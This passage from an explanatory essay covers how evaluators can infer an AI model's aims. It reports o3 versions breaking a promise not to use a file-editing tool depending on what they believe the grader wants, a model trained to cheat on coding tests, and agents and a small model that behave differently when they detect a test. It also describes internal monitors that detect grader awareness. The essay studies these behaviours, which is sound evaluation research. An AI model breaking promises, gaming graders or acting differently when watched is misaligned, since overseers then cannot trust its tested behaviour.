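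They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it could not finish the job without it. This time, the invented documents were about whether the grader or OpenAI's leadership cared more about honesty. The models broke their promise at these rates:

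| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A task that tempted the model to falsify a report showed a similar pattern. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a further test, the average gap on one coding choice rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that another organisation had trained to cheat on programming tests.

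This is much better evidence about a model's aims than a record of how often it keeps promises. But it does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The o3 results come from a single training run. The method also assumes that the extra training changed only the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check this broadly on unrelated tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have absorbed the documents or might have failed to recall them. More capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

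### Agents that recognise a test

Suppose Feest had watched the stop signs in Berkeley from a marked police car. He could not have told a driver who always stops from one who stops only when she sees the police, however long he watched.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies this problem for AI systems. He calls two hypotheses about a system's aims or rules normatively indistinguishable if they give the same probability to everything an evaluator could observe. His theorem makes three assumptions:

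1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system can respond to cues that are correlated with being tested.
3. At least two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of a test record depends on how likely the evaluator is to ask each question and how likely the system is to give each answer. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so any given record is as likely under one as under the other, and no analysis of the records can provide evidence for one over the other.

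The conclusion rests almost entirely on the third assumption, and would follow from it even if the system could not recognise tests. The second assumption makes such pairs of hypotheses easy to construct and explains why adding more tests of the same recognisable kind may not help. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that well-behaved systems are deceptive, or that testing them is useless.

He illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails were always visible during the test but appeared only half the time afterwards. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky short cut when it saw too few guardrails. Over 100,000 trials in each setting, they failed at these rates:

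| Agent | During the test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

He also trained a small language model to give one response when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not. It did so perfectly with the original wording, but gave the intended response only 15.9% of the time when he paraphrased the instructions. This shows that it is easy to build a model that responds differently when told it is being evaluated, but not that ordinary training produces one.

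Evaluators can limit the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. Let I measure how much a system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for certainty. Let V be the largest difference between the test and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of action. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally common, and a system's only cue lets it guess which one it is in with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1, so no kind of action can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in ordinary use than in tests. This limit is reassuring about minor faults, but much less so about an act that would be disastrous even once. The evaluator also has to know how well the system can tell tests from ordinary use.

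Evidence from inside a system could help distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for instance when two models behave alike but only one checks whether it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which is evidence that the pattern influenced its behaviour.

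As with Alice's poker decision, the evaluator still has to know what the internal activity means. Santos-Grueiro accepts that current tools may not be good enough for firm guarantees.

### Reporting the result

Anyone who reports an inferred value should state the assumed link from values to action, the alternatives the evidence has not ruled out, and an observation that would change the verdict. The assumed link needs to be specific, since even a slightly wrong discount factor can badly distort an inferred reward function. Two of the verdicts above might read as follows:

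| | The woman prefers salad but takes cake on impulse | The late version of o3 tends to side with its grader |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed link | Her advance orders reflect her preference, and her choices at the counter often do not | The documents changed only the model's beliefs about what each party wants, and it acted on those beliefs |
| Alternatives not ruled out | She orders salad to impress the colleague who collects the orders | The documents about the grader were more convincing than those about the leadership |
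| What would change the verdict | She usually orders cake when she can order ahead in private | The gap disappears when researchers change the same beliefs in another way |

The observer should also state which situations his verdict covers. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. An observer who cannot name anything that would change his verdict should say that it rests on his assumptions.
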